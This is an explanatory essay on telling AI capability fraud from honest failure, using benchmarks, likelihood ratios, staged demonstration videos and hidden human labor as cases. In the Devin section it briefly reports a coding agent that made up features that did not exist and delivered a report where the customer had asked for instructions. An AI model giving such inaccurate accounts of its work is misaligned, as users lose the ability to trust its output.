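# Telling capability fraud from honest failure in AI product claims

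## What a capability claim asserts and how it can be false

A capability claim is a statement that a named artificial intelligence (AI) system does a named task, under stated or implied conditions, at some rate of success. Companies make such claims in advertisements, research papers, launch videos and investor pitches. Some of the claims are false, and the people who rely on them can rarely repeat the tests. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) draws on a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies and identifies 283 between 2012 and 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself.

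Capability fraud is a materially false or misleading capability claim made knowingly or recklessly to win money, customers or standing. Honest failure is a capability claim that turns out to be false, though the people who made it believed it and had some basis for it. The two can look the same from outside. If a brochure reports a score of 96% and the product scores 70% in a customer's office, its makers may have lied, or they may have tested it on tidier documents than the customer has.

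### Models, benchmarks and leaderboards

Most current AI products are built on a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers set the weights by training, in which a program runs the function on many examples, called the training data, and adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its training data usually include a large part of the public web. Customers buy a system, which consists of the model plus standing instructions, filters, search tools and whatever else the company has added.

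Developers and outsiders mostly use benchmarks to measure what a system can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and its grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as correct. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their scores. First place on a well-known leaderboard is good advertising, even when the lead is tiny. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best systems' scores had bunched together and small gaps between them were hard to interpret. It also cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

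Even a large and stable difference in scores does not support a claim about ability until there is evidence that the grader measures that ability. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examines five common set-ups for testing agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. No one had assessed the grader's validity for any of the five in a form that the paper's statistical model could use. A score of 82% therefore does not establish that an agent has 82% of the intended capability. When the grader is a fixed rule, it remains an open question whether the rule checks the right thing.

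### The parts of a claim

Tallow, an invented product, reads scanned invoices and copies the details into a firm's accounts. Its maker advertises that Tallow "reads invoices with 96% accuracy", and the claim is true of a test the company ran. But it doesn't specify which system the company tested, on which task, under which conditions, how the company counted success, or how much human help the system had.

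First, the system tested may differ from the one sold. In the test, Tallow used the maker's largest model and read each invoice three times, keeping the most common answer, while subscribers get a smaller model and a single reading. A difference can also arise after the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of leading AI companies, describes "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same but its instructions, filters, tools or routing rules change, so an old test result no longer describes the product in use.

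Tallow's advertised 96% can be literally true, yet a buyer would be wrong to rely on it in any of the following cases. The figure may count single fields, such as the date or the amount owed. If an invoice has ten fields and errors are independent, Tallow then gets a whole invoice right only 0.96¹⁰ of the time, or about 66%. The test invoices may all have been typed, in English and cleanly scanned, while the customer's arrive as photographs of creased paper. The company may also leave out the invoices Tallow rejected. If Tallow rejected 300 of 1,000 invoices as unreadable and got 672 of the other 700 right, it was right on 96% of the invoices it attempted but only 67% of those the customer needed. Finally, two clerks may have corrected doubtful fields before anybody scored the output, so that the 96% measures the combined work of Tallow and the clerks.

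In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, brought a case about an accuracy figure that was measured on one kind of text and advertised for another. According to the complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company sold a tool for telling AI-written text from human text, mainly marketing copy, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. On a mix of human and AI text from outside academia, their best published accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written items. Workado had not tested the tool on marketing copy or on the output of the other chatbots named in its advertisements.

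What a success rate measures can also shift easily, even in the agency's own publicity. The tool caught 53% of AI-written text, but in its press release the FTC reported that figure as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content and compared it to a coin toss. A coin toss would also have flagged half of the human-written text. The 74.5% overall accuracy implies that the tool flagged much less than half, if both figures come from the same test.

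Sometimes a dispute over a capability claim is entirely about one setting. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California ran Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service, on members of the US Congress at the default confidence threshold, and it falsely matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should require 95% or 99% confidence before accepting a match. Raji and colleagues point out that Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and that the advice to raise them was in manuals that users did not read.

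True claims can also combine into a false one. Tallow's maker might cite its test result alongside a survey in which firms with error-free invoice records saved ten hours a week, then advertise that Tallow saves ten hours a week. But nobody has shown that Tallow, which scored 96% on the test, produces error-free records. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark result can support several limited inferences without supporting the chain that somebody builds from them.

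*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). This distinction gives a seller another defense. Tallow's maker can answer every failed invoice by saying that Tallow is able to read such invoices, given a better scan or other instructions. That may be true, but the buyer paid for performance at a stated rate, and an investigator can test that rate.

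### Rival explanations

Once a claim has failed, an investigator has at least six explanations to compare.

| Explanation | How it would produce Tallow's 96% | Could the makers have believed the figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Nobody ran the test, or somebody altered the results | Not the person who invented it; colleagues who repeated it, yes |
| Hidden human work | Clerks do part of the reading | Not the managers who pay the clerks; sales staff and investors, perhaps |
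| Selective reporting | The company tested twelve versions and published the best score | Yes, if staff wrote off the weaker runs as faulty trials |
| Contamination | The test invoices, or close copies, were in the training data | Yes, if a program collected them by accident |
| Faulty grader | The scoring program accepts wrong amounts | Yes, until somebody reads the answers |
| Brittle performance | Tallow does read the test invoices and fails on other layouts | Yes, if nobody tried other layouts |

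Each has real examples. ScaleFactor, a start-up, told investors and small businesses that its AI could replace accountants, but former employees said that dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its Chinese-to-English translation matched human quality. Raji and colleagues recount that outside researchers compared whole documents instead of single sentences, brought in expert translators, and found that the translation did not match human quality. The different result came more from the change in evaluation than from any change in the system.

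Several explanations can hold at once. Raji and colleagues observe that false statements about a product often accompany other defects in it, and give IBM's Watson as an example: a system that may have done some specific medical tasks well, which IBM sold as a remedy for much larger problems. The same happens inside a single number. Suppose Tallow falls from 96% in its test to 70% in use, and that leaked invoices account for 5 of the 26 lost points, a lenient grader for 6 and unfamiliar layouts for 15. An investigator who finds the leak and stops there has explained less than a fifth of the gap. (Real effects overlap and will rarely add up so neatly.)

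### Whether the claim was false and whether its makers knew

An outsider can determine fairly well whether the 96% was true by running Tallow on 1,000 fresh invoices of the advertised kind. With a sample that size, chance seldom moves the score by much more than one percentage point either way. The result does not show what anyone at the company believed. Cen and Alur (2024) write in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that audits confined to querying a system "cannot speak to the intentions of AI developers".

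More sophisticated technical tests mostly have the same limit. A statistical test may show that a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, but not whether an engineer added them or a web scraper collected them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that many models may have trained on benchmark data and that most developers neither track nor disclose it, so a company can plausibly say it did not know, and can preserve that defence by never checking.

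Hidden human work comes closest to an exception, because somebody has to hire the workers. Even then, the investigator must ask who knew. Managers, marketers and sales staff stand between the engineers who run a test and the customer who reads the advertisement, and any of them can drop a caveat, carelessly or deliberately. A company may also publish a score in good faith, later learn that the grader was broken, and keep advertising the score. The claim is equally false throughout, but it is no longer an honest failure once the company knows about the grader.

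A claim can also be dishonest when its figure is roughly accurate. Someone may invent a figure that happens to be close to the true one, and re-running the test will then reveal nothing wrong.

Some legal actions require only the first answer. The FTC can act against a misleading product claim without showing intent to deceive, and its one count against Workado alleges that the accuracy claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated when made. The complaint does not address whether anyone at the company had read the students' lower figures. Many fraud charges, however, require scienter, meaning knowing or reckless deception. People who sincerely believed a claim but had no basis for it fall outside honest failure, yet they may not have committed fraud. Whether they were reckless depends on what they ignored.

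### Four levels of access

What an investigator can establish depends on what the company lets them see. The lowest level of access is to published outputs: papers, scores, sample answers and demonstration videos. Investigators can check these for inconsistencies but can do little else with them. At the second level, which auditors call black-box access, investigators can run their own tasks on the product and count the successes. At the third level, they get the model's weights, or at least its token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token. Unusually high probabilities for the exact wording of a test can be a sign that the model was trained on it. The fourth level is access to internal records: training data, logs of every test run, messages, minutes and payroll.

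*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses finer divisions, and its comparison of methods shows that the four levels do not strictly build on one another. An auditor who has only documents cannot run any test questions. So an investigator with all the e-mails but no working product may learn what the makers believed without being able to tell whether it was true.

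Cen and Alur recommend black-box access as the minimum for any audit because only the trained model shows how the product behaves. The same training data or procedure can yield models that behave quite differently. This is a good argument for using black-box access to test whether a claim is false. They agree with Casper and colleagues that an auditor needs more access to judge intent. Brundage and colleagues make the same distinction, judging that audits with limited access may detect unintentional errors but are less likely to detect fraud. They reported in January 2026 that most outside assessments of AI companies still relied on public information and publicly available products, the two lowest levels.

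### Weighing the evidence

A poor score in an outside test is consistent with both fraud and honest failure, so describing it as "consistent with fraud" is nearly worthless. Forensic scientists have dealt with this problem for decades. Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, a primer for lawyers, give the example of gunshot residue on a suspect's hands. The residue fits the account in which the suspect fired a gun, but that means little without considering how probable the residue is on another account, such as the suspect having stood near the shooting. The likelihood ratio quantifies this comparison by dividing the probability of the evidence under one explanation by its probability under another. A ratio of 1 favors neither explanation, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more strongly the evidence favors one over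 the other.

All the figures in the following example are invented. An investigator has a failed claim and, from experience of similar ones, expects one fraud for every nine honest failures. The prior odds of fraud are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Outsiders now repeat the company's test and get a much lower score. Such a shortfall appears in 80% of frauds and 60% of honest failures, a likelihood ratio of 80/60, or 4/3. The new odds are the old odds times the ratio:

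1/9 × 4/3 = 4/27, a probability of 4/31, or about 13%.

The investigator then gains access to internal records and finds an order to hide failed tests. Such orders turn up in 30% of frauds and 1% of honest failures, a ratio of 30:

4/27 × 30 = 120/27, a probability of 120/147, or about 82%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Among 1,000 failed claims, there are 100 frauds and 900 honest failures. The shortfall appears in 80 of the frauds and 540 of the honest failures. Of these, 24 frauds and about 5 honest failures also involve an order to hide failures. The shortfall barely changes the probability of fraud because it is common in both groups. Finding an order raises the probability a lot, even though most frauds involve no such order. Because most frauds lack one, a search that finds no order does little to clear the company, lowering the probability only from 13% to about 9%.

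The conclusion depends heavily on the prior probability. The same two pieces of evidence raise a prior of 1% to about 29%, and a prior of 50% to about 98%. In *Twelve Guiding Principles and Recommendations for Dealing with Quantitative Evidence*, Balding, Fenton and colleagues (2017) advise statisticians to justify their priors or try a range of them. They also warn that a likelihood ratio for one question may have no bearing on the next. A mark can match a suspect's shoe without showing that the suspect committed the crime. Similarly, a likelihood ratio of a million for the claim that the model saw the test questions does not carry over to the claim that the company cheated.

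Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent within each explanation. Among frauds, the shortfall must be equally common with or without an order to hide failures, and the same must be true among honest failures. If it isn't, the product can be badly wrong. At the English murder trial of Sally Clark in 1999, a paediatrician testified that the chance of two cot deaths in an affluent family was 1 in 73 million. He had reached this figure by squaring an estimate of about 1 in 8,500 for a single death. Squaring it was unjustified because two children in one family share genes and a home, so their deaths could not be assumed to be independent.

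In a dispute about AI, counting the same evidence twice is likely to look harmless. An investigator finds the order in an e-mail, then finds it again in the minutes of a meeting where somebody read the e-mail aloud. Giving each document a likelihood ratio of 30 multiplies the odds of fraud by 900 and raises its probability from 13% to over 99%, even though there was only one order. The same mistake can occur when two laboratories each report a shortfall caused by the same faulty grader. The investigator can avoid it by asking how probable the second clue is under each explanation once the first is known. Minutes that only repeat the e-mail are about equally probable under either explanation, so their ratio is close to 1.

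## Staged, edited and selected demonstrations

A demonstration shows a system doing a task once, and viewers infer that it can do the task again. Most outsiders see only a video, which is the lowest of the four levels of access. Even if every frame of the video is authentic, the system may not be able to repeat the task.

Suppose Tallow's maker wants a launch film in which an employee lays a creased invoice on a desk, says "Enter this, please" and watches the right figures appear. Tallow can't do this reliably, so the crew records thirty attempts and keeps one that worked. The editor cuts the four minutes Tallow spent processing. The employee speaks one short sentence on camera, but the real instruction, typed beforehand, specifies where to find the total and includes two solved examples. The crew has also picked an invoice from a supplier whose layout Tallow handles well. If this still fails,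 a clerk in the next room can enter the figures by hand. Engineers call this teleoperation when the hidden person is steering a robot. Or the editor can paste in figures prepared before filming, without running Tallow at all.

Retakes in a demo film hide how often the system succeeds, and cuts hide how long it takes. Leaving the prompts off screen or hand-picking the invoice hides the conditions under which it succeeded. If a clerk did the task or someone pasted in the text, the film no longer shows the system's work. Disclosing one of these practices in a caption does not excuse hiding another.

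### What one good take is worth

If a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one good take is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a system succeeds 10% of the time, a crew that films 30 attempts has about a 96% chance of getting at least one good take (1 − 0.9³⁰), and on average it gets three to choose from. If the system succeeds only 1% of the time, the chance of a good take in 30 attempts is still about 26%, and 299 attempts raise it to 95%. Software may be able to run 299 attempts unattended in one night.

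Suppose viewers want to know whether a system succeeds 90% of the time or 10%. If the company commits in advance to publishing its only attempt, a success is nine times as likely with the better system, a likelihood ratio of 9. If the company films 30 attempts and publishes the best, the better system is practically certain to produce a success, and the worse one has a 96% chance. The ratio is then about 1.04, so viewers learn almost nothing from the video, even if it is identical to the single-attempt video.

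Splicing takes together makes a demonstration much more misleading. If a demonstration has six scenes and each works 10% of the time, a continuous run succeeds about once in a million tries. If the crew records 30 takes of each scene and cuts between scenes, each scene has about a 96% chance of working at least once, and the crew has about a 77% chance of getting a flawless film.

The formula assumes independence, which can fail in either direction. A program that always gives the same output for the same input will fail thirty times in the same way. More often the crew changes the wording or the lighting after each failure, so p rises as filming goes on and the formula understates the chance of success. Retakes can also be innocent, since crews reshoot when an actor stumbles over a line. The viewer needs to know how many takes the crew threw away because the system failed, and videos almost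 never include that number. (Estimating the true success rate takes repeated trials, a subject for a later section.)

### Google's Gemini video

On December 6, 2023, Google introduced Gemini, a family of models that accept images as well as text. In a six-minute launch video, a pair of hands draws a duck, plays games and does a sleight-of-hand trick, while a voice, apparently Gemini's, comments on events as they happen. But a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had filmed the footage first, then prompted the model with still frames and typed text. According to Assembly, a manufacturing magazine, the researchers picked the best interactions and edited them together with a synthesized voice.

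Google itself had published much of the method on the day of the launch. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post by a creative director at the company, goes through many of the prompts. When shown three photographs of a hand one at a time, Gemini described an open hand, a person knocking on a wooden door and two extended fingers. It identified rock, paper, scissors when one prompt combined the pictures and added, "Hint: it's a game." For a trick with a ball under one of three cups, the prompt numbered the cups, defined a notation for the ball's position and worked through two swaps before asking about a third. Chen also admitted that the model sometimes got the answer wrong when two empty cups were swapped.

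Gemini could reason about still pictures with some coaching, but the video suggested that it could follow live events unaided. Kelley Drye, a US law firm, records that the video's opening caption read "Sequences shortened throughout". A second notice, in the description below the "more" button, explained that Google had cut the delay before Gemini's answers and trimmed the answers themselves. A link to Chen's post appeared beside it. Both notices concerned only time and length, so somebody who read them but did not follow the link would still have believed that Gemini was watching and listening.

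Google gave two defenses of the video that fit together poorly. *Outcry ensues after Google edits Gemini AI demo video* (Morphy) reproduces a statement in which the company called it "an illustrative depiction of the possibilities of interacting with Gemini". Days later, Google vice president Sissie Hsiao called it "completely real", saying that all the prompts and responses were real (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). An illustration of possibilities need not record anything that happened, whereas a video of a real test should show how the testers ran it. Hsiao was responding to a charge of fabrication, but the main complaint was that viewers saw speech and moving images in place of the actual inputs.

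Timing was one of the clues that first made experts suspicious. Assembly explains that running images through such a large model took too much computation for live video to be practical. That was good evidence that the timing had been edited, but Google had already disclosed that it had reduced the delay. The clue is also no longer useful, because assistants that talk about a live camera feed have since become ordinary products.

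Frame analysis has a similar limit, because it can find a cut but can't recover what the editor removed. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, describes an April 2024 video from the start-up Builder.ai that cuts away and returns once the code exists. From such a cut alone, a viewer can't tell whether the editor trimmed a wait or discarded a failure, or whether a person wrote the code.

An investigator can test the system more directly by repeating the published prompts, but only with the same version, which the public did not have in this case. The video probably showed Gemini Ultra, the largest model, while Google opened the weaker Gemini Pro to users a week later, so a failure on Pro would have proved little about the video. With the right model, an investigator can run each prompt many times to see whether the published answer is typical, and run it again without the hints to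 see how much they contributed. The investigator still won't learn how many other prompts Google's staff tried first.

*Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (BBB National Programs, 2024) describes a later inquiry by the National Advertising Division, an advertising watchdog, into whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video prompts, and how quickly. Google agreed to unlist the video, which removed it from search results, and to keep it viewable alongside Chen's post. The division did not rule on the merits. According to Kelley Drye, the division was not concerned that the video and the post together would mislead consumers.

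The footage was the same before and after the review, and only the material presented with it changed. It seems right to judge disclosed editing by that material. A disclosure protects viewers if they see it with the claim and it covers the edit that matters. Neither condition was met for someone who came across the video by itself in December 2023.

### Tesla's 2016 self-driving video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through streets and along a highway before parking. Fortune (2023) notes that the man in the driver's seat never takes the wheel. According to the opening caption, he is there "only for legal reasons" and "The car is driving itself." Elon Musk, the chief executive, promoted the video with the words "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

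More than five years later, in a July 2022 deposition, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, Ashok Elluswamy, testified about how the company had made the video. The deposition was for a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla had crashed in 2018. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters story, reports that the car followed a predetermined route with the help of 3D mapping. Drivers took control during test runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while trying to park with nobody inside. Elluswamy said the video did not show how the system in a production car performed at the time.

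The testimony is consistent with the car having completed the published take without human input, but it means the video is not evidence that a customer's car could do the same. Outsiders would have had trouble learning this from the footage, because a mapped route looks like any other and the car hit the fence in a different take. An investigator could have borrowed a customer's Tesla and tried the drive. If the car had failed, that would have shown that the product fell short, but not that Tesla had prepared the route. The New York Times reported the mapping and the crash in 2021 from anonymous sources, before a named employee confirmed them under oath.

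Elluswamy said the video was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system". Companies can honestly film products that don't exist yet, just as carmakers have shown concept cars for decades, but viewers need to be able to tell that they are watching a concept. The Drive reports that Musk told staff the publicity would not present the features as something the car could already do, and notes that the video's opening message is in the present tense. Tesla's warnings that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel were a limited disclosure, but they were separate from the video, and its caption contradicted them. A later section discusses whether such evidence establishes liability.

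### An advertisement older than its author

Google's 2025 Super Bowl advertising campaign featured one small business from each US state. The Wisconsin advertisement suggested that a shop called Wisconsin Cheese Mart had used Gemini to write a description of gouda for its website. The description included the false claim that gouda accounted for "50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption". A critic on X took the figure for a hallucination, a falsehood that a language model makes up.

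Jerry Dischler, a Google Cloud executive, replied that the figure was "not a hallucination" because several websites contained it, Fortune (2025) reported. The shop's owner, Ken McNulty, agreed that the number came from another website. He says in WPR's *Wisconsin Cheese Mart featured in national Super Bowl ad* that he asked Google to change the advertisement after hearing about the mistake. Google removed the number.

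The Verge, a technology news site, then looked up the shop's page in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. Thurrott, another technology site, reports that the description was already there in August 2020, with the wrong figure. Google announced its first Gemini model more than three years later. Both sides had been arguing about where Gemini got its facts, but Gizmodo's *Google's AI Super Bowl Ad Fiasco Somehow Gets Worse* concluded that Gemini had not written the text.

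An archive search takes little effort, anyone can repeat it, and a dated copy proves that the text existed by that date. Here it proves that Gemini did not write the shop's original description. It doesn't quite prove that Gemini never produced the words in the advertisement, because a model that can search the web may find an existing description and return it word for word. The claim that the words came out of Gemini would then be literally true, but viewers would still have seen copying where the advertisement suggested writing. Alternatively, an editor may have used the shop's text as a placeholder that nobody replaced. Dischler's reply suggests that he believed Gemini had produced the text, though one executive's belief reveals little about what the people who made the film knew. If an archive search finds no earlier copy, the text may still be old.

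### Cognition's Devin

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched Devin, a coding agent it called "the first AI software engineer". The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs* quotes the company's statement that Devin had "even completed real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelance work. A video showed one of these jobs, which involved a computer vision model for detecting road damage.

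The customer's request was public, so critics could compare it with what Cognition had typed. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, the customer wanted to run the models in a certain repository, a shared folder of code, and asked for "detailed instructions" for doing so on EC2, Amazon's service for renting computers. Cognition gave Devin the first part of the request, left out the part about instructions and told it to figure things out. Devin ran the model and compiled a report instead of writing the instructions the customer had asked for.

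Critics also inspected the files and found that the error Devin fixed in the video was in a file Devin had created, not one from the customer's repository. Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, did the requested work in about half an hour, while Devin took many hours. Futurism's *Blame Devin* quotes Brown calling the performance "kind of impressive" but the promise that viewers could watch Devin get paid for work "just a lie".

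The missing half of the request, found by comparing the prompts, is more damaging than what the files showed, because it contradicts the definite claim that Devin completed the job. Comparing the files corrected an impression that Devin had repaired the customer's software. Cognition had written on its launch page only that Devin "writes and debugs code to run a computer vision model", which is compatible with Devin debugging its own code, as programmers constantly do.

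Replying to critics, the Cognition employee in the video conceded that he had not copied the request word for word and explained that Devin was already running on an EC2 machine (quoted in Turing Post). This is a believable reason for leaving out the part about setting one up, and it makes an honest mistake more plausible. The claim was still false, because the customer would not have received the instructions.

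Cognition's own launch page also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues it attempted on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source software. The best earlier system working without help resolved 1.96%. If Devin had succeeded on Upwork jobs at the same rate as on SWE-bench, 20 attempts would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Nobody has shown that Cognition tried 20 jobs, and Upwork jobs differ from SWE-bench issues. Still, readers of that page had good reason to think the video showed one of Devin's better attempts.

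The first detailed outside trial came in January 2025. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reports 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results from 20 tasks given to Devin at Answer.AI, a research company.

| Type of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyze existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
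| Modify an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Devin moved data from one online service to another and built a planet tracker from instructions sent from a phone. But it spent more than a day attempting a deployment that the hosting service did not support, and it made up features that did not exist. One colleague spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a new feature, then gave up and wrote it without Devin in about 90 minutes.

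Husain and colleagues could find no pattern to which tasks would work, and their results give only weak evidence of one. All three successes were outside the two categories involving existing code, which contained nine of the 20 tasks. If the successes had been distributed at random, all three would have fallen outside those categories about one time in seven.

This trial is especially useful because outsiders chose the tasks and published the failures. But the testers judged success themselves, and they counted one piece of research as a success although its code was not fully correct. Devin also handled several of their specialized in-house tools badly, so another firm might have had better results. And they tested Devin many months after the video, so the trial can't establish what it could do in March 2024.

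Devin has since become a large business. In December 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that it had raised over $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion, and that its revenue was running at more than $1.4 billion a year. It names Goldman Sachs, NASA and the US Navy among its customers, and says that Citi has deployed Devin across 14,000 engineers. Sales on this scale are decent evidence that many firms find today's Devin useful, but they don't show that the 2024 claim was true. Nor are the faults in the 2024 video evidence about today's product. The announcement also quotes an engineer who calls a productivity gain of 10 to 15 times "a lower bound". The retake formula applies to testimonials too, because a company with thousands of users can easily find an enthusiastic one.

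### Robots and their operators

Viewers can see that a humanoid robot really moves, but they can't see whether software or a person is controlling it. In December 2025, a video from a Tesla event in Miami showed Optimus, the company's humanoid robot, knocking over water bottles, raising both hands to its head and falling backward. Because the gesture looked like someone pulling off a virtual-reality headset, many viewers inferred that a remote operator had taken one off while the robot was still copying the operator's movements.

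Remote control by a human operator is the most natural explanation, since a robot without a headset has little reason to reach for one. The gesture isn't quite conclusive, because engineers often train robots on recordings of human operators, and a robot might reproduce a gesture that ended many of the recordings. Logs of the commands sent to the robot would settle the matter, but outsiders rarely see them.

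Remote control is not deceptive when buyers know about it. When 1X opened orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it told customers that a remote operator could guide the robot through chores it had not learned. A video of NEO folding laundry may therefore show a service the buyer will get, but it is not evidence that NEO can fold laundry by itself unless the company says which parts were autonomous.

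In November 2025, the Chinese carmaker Xpeng's humanoid robot IRON walked so smoothly on stage that people online claimed there was a person inside. The company responded by cutting open the covering of the robot's leg to expose the machinery. This was a good test of that accusation, because a human leg and a mechanical one look nothing alike under the skin. To be sure that nobody swapped a robot in for a person, observers also need to see the opened robot walk. Even then, the machinery doesn't show whether the robot was choosing its own steps, following a recorded routine or obeying an operator.

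If a robot keeps working after an observer cuts its wireless connection, a remote operator can't be steering it, but it could still be following a recorded routine. The observer can test for that by moving an object or blocking the robot's path. If the robot stops when the connection is cut, that doesn't prove fraud, because some robots run their models on a distant computer and stop when they lose contact with it.

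### Live trials on an outsider's tasks

An unedited live trial removes most of these doubts, provided the company does not control the tasks. An outside tester first fixes the product version and the conditions in the claim, then draws tasks at random from the kind of work the company advertises. For Devin in 2024, those could have been twenty recent Upwork jobs, each with the customer's full request as the prompt. The tester writes down the success criteria before the first attempt, keeps a clock in view, and reports every attempt, including abandoned ones. A second observer watches the company's staff, because a live audience can miss a hidden operator as easily as someone watching a video can.

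Even a short trial of this sort is far more informative than a polished film. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of completing three tasks out of three, while one that succeeds 10% of the time has a 0.1% chance (0.1³). The likelihood ratio is 729, compared with 1.04 for a film of the best of 30 takes.

A failure in a live trial is weaker evidence than a clean run. The 90% system will fail at least one of the three tasks about 27% of the time, and a poor network connection or an ambiguous request can spoil an attempt through no fault of the product. The outsider can repeat a spoiled attempt, but should decide beforehand which faults allow a repeat and report the original result as well, so that repeats don't hide real failures the way retakes do.

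## Hidden human workers and substituted models

A product can pass a live trial even if a hidden person is doing the work. If an outsider gives Tallow three invoices and gets the right figures each time, this shows that Tallow's maker can get invoices read, but not that software reads them. A customer who only wants the figures may not care, unless the invoices are confidential. Investors should care a great deal, because if the company pays a person to read each invoice, its costs rise with every sale.

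### Traces of human labor

Time is the easiest trace to measure. Suppose 20 clerks secretly read Tallow's invoices and take three minutes over each. An investigator who submits one invoice waits three minutes, which a slow program might also need. An investigator who submits 1,000 at once gets the first 20 back after three minutes and the last after 150. Now suppose instead that Tallow openly sends the doubtful 10% of invoices to the same clerks. About 900 come back within seconds, and the other 100 arrive over the next 15 minutes. Both products have a queue, but only the honest one returns a large batch of fast answers, so the investigator should plot all the waiting times and not just average them. (It is wise to get permission first, since a flood of requests can look like an attack.)

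Software and hidden workers both slow down under load, and many services cap simultaneous requests, but the timing of delays can help to tell them apart. An investigator can submit a similar invoice every hour for some weeks. Delays caused by busy servers should follow customer traffic, while delays caused by clerks should follow staffing, such as lunch breaks, shift changes, or a public holiday in the Philippines when American customers are at work. A product that discloses human review will show the same staffing pattern, but only in the invoices that people review.

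The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* describes how 700 programmers could pose as a coding assistant. They could serve at most 700 sessions at once, and customers would grow suspicious of replies that took 10 to 30 minutes. Showing each programmer's typing live would disguise some of the delay. If managers then paid bonuses for finishing within three minutes, programmers in 2024 would have used a language model, and the company could have done the same without them. The argument is good for writing code in 2024 but much weaker for jobs that no available program could do. It also implies that hidden workers are harder for investigators to detect once they use AI themselves, because their work has fewer human traces.

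Mistakes are one such trace. A tired typist swaps neighboring digits, entering 5,418 for 5,148, or skips a line. Programs that read images confuse characters that look alike, such as 8 and B, and language models fill gaps with plausible but invented details. An investigator can submit invoices likely to cause each kind of mistake and count how often each kind appears. But an honest product with human review will also contain typing errors, because reviewers type corrections, and a model trained on clerks' records may reproduce the clerks' mistakes.

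Outsiders can also look for the workers by reading job advertisements for night-shift data entry and contacting former contractors, who may be willing to talk. Checking payroll requires access to internal records. A job advertisement alone is weak evidence, because honest AI companies also hire people to label training data, answer customers and check doubtful results. Comparing hours of labor with the volume of work is more informative. If Tallow processes 20,000 invoices a day at three minutes each, doing everything by hand takes 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts. Checking 10% takes 12 or 13 shifts. If payroll shows 120 clerks on duty each day, that is far too many for light review, unless most of them were doing something else. Payroll doesn't show whether workers were given a draft answer to correct or an empty form, but contractors can often say which they saw, and reviewers at an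 honest company would mostly describe drafts.

### Nate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to make online shopping quicker. When a shopper pressed "buy" in its app, Nate was supposed to fill in the size, address and payment details on the retailer's website for a $1 fee. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) alleges in a civil complaint that Saniger raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI completed these purchases, when contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand.

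The complaint alleges that Saniger told one investor that the automation rate was above 90%, and another that an average order took 10 seconds. When an employee of a venture capital fund asked him in February 2020 how often "a human needs to get involved", he allegedly replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and exceeded 99% on the sites his target customers used most. According to the SEC, people were completing virtually all orders manually at the time.

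The fund had asked him how often people stepped in, which, if the SEC is right, was nearly every time. His written answer covered "the automation piece only" and assumed a user base that fairly represented the entire world. A defense lawyer might argue that he was describing how one component would perform on a broad sample of shops, but that was not what the fund had asked.

Two funds invested $4 million each in spring 2020, and investors bought about $34 million of shares in a second round that closed in June 2021. Saniger also sold $3 million of his own stock that month. On June 11 an employee confirmed to him on Slack that the automation rate was "essentially zero". This message is strong evidence of what Saniger knew in June 2021, but it came more than 15 months after the 93% to 97% answer. The SEC relies on the regular updates he received from his engineers as evidence of what he knew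 in 2020.

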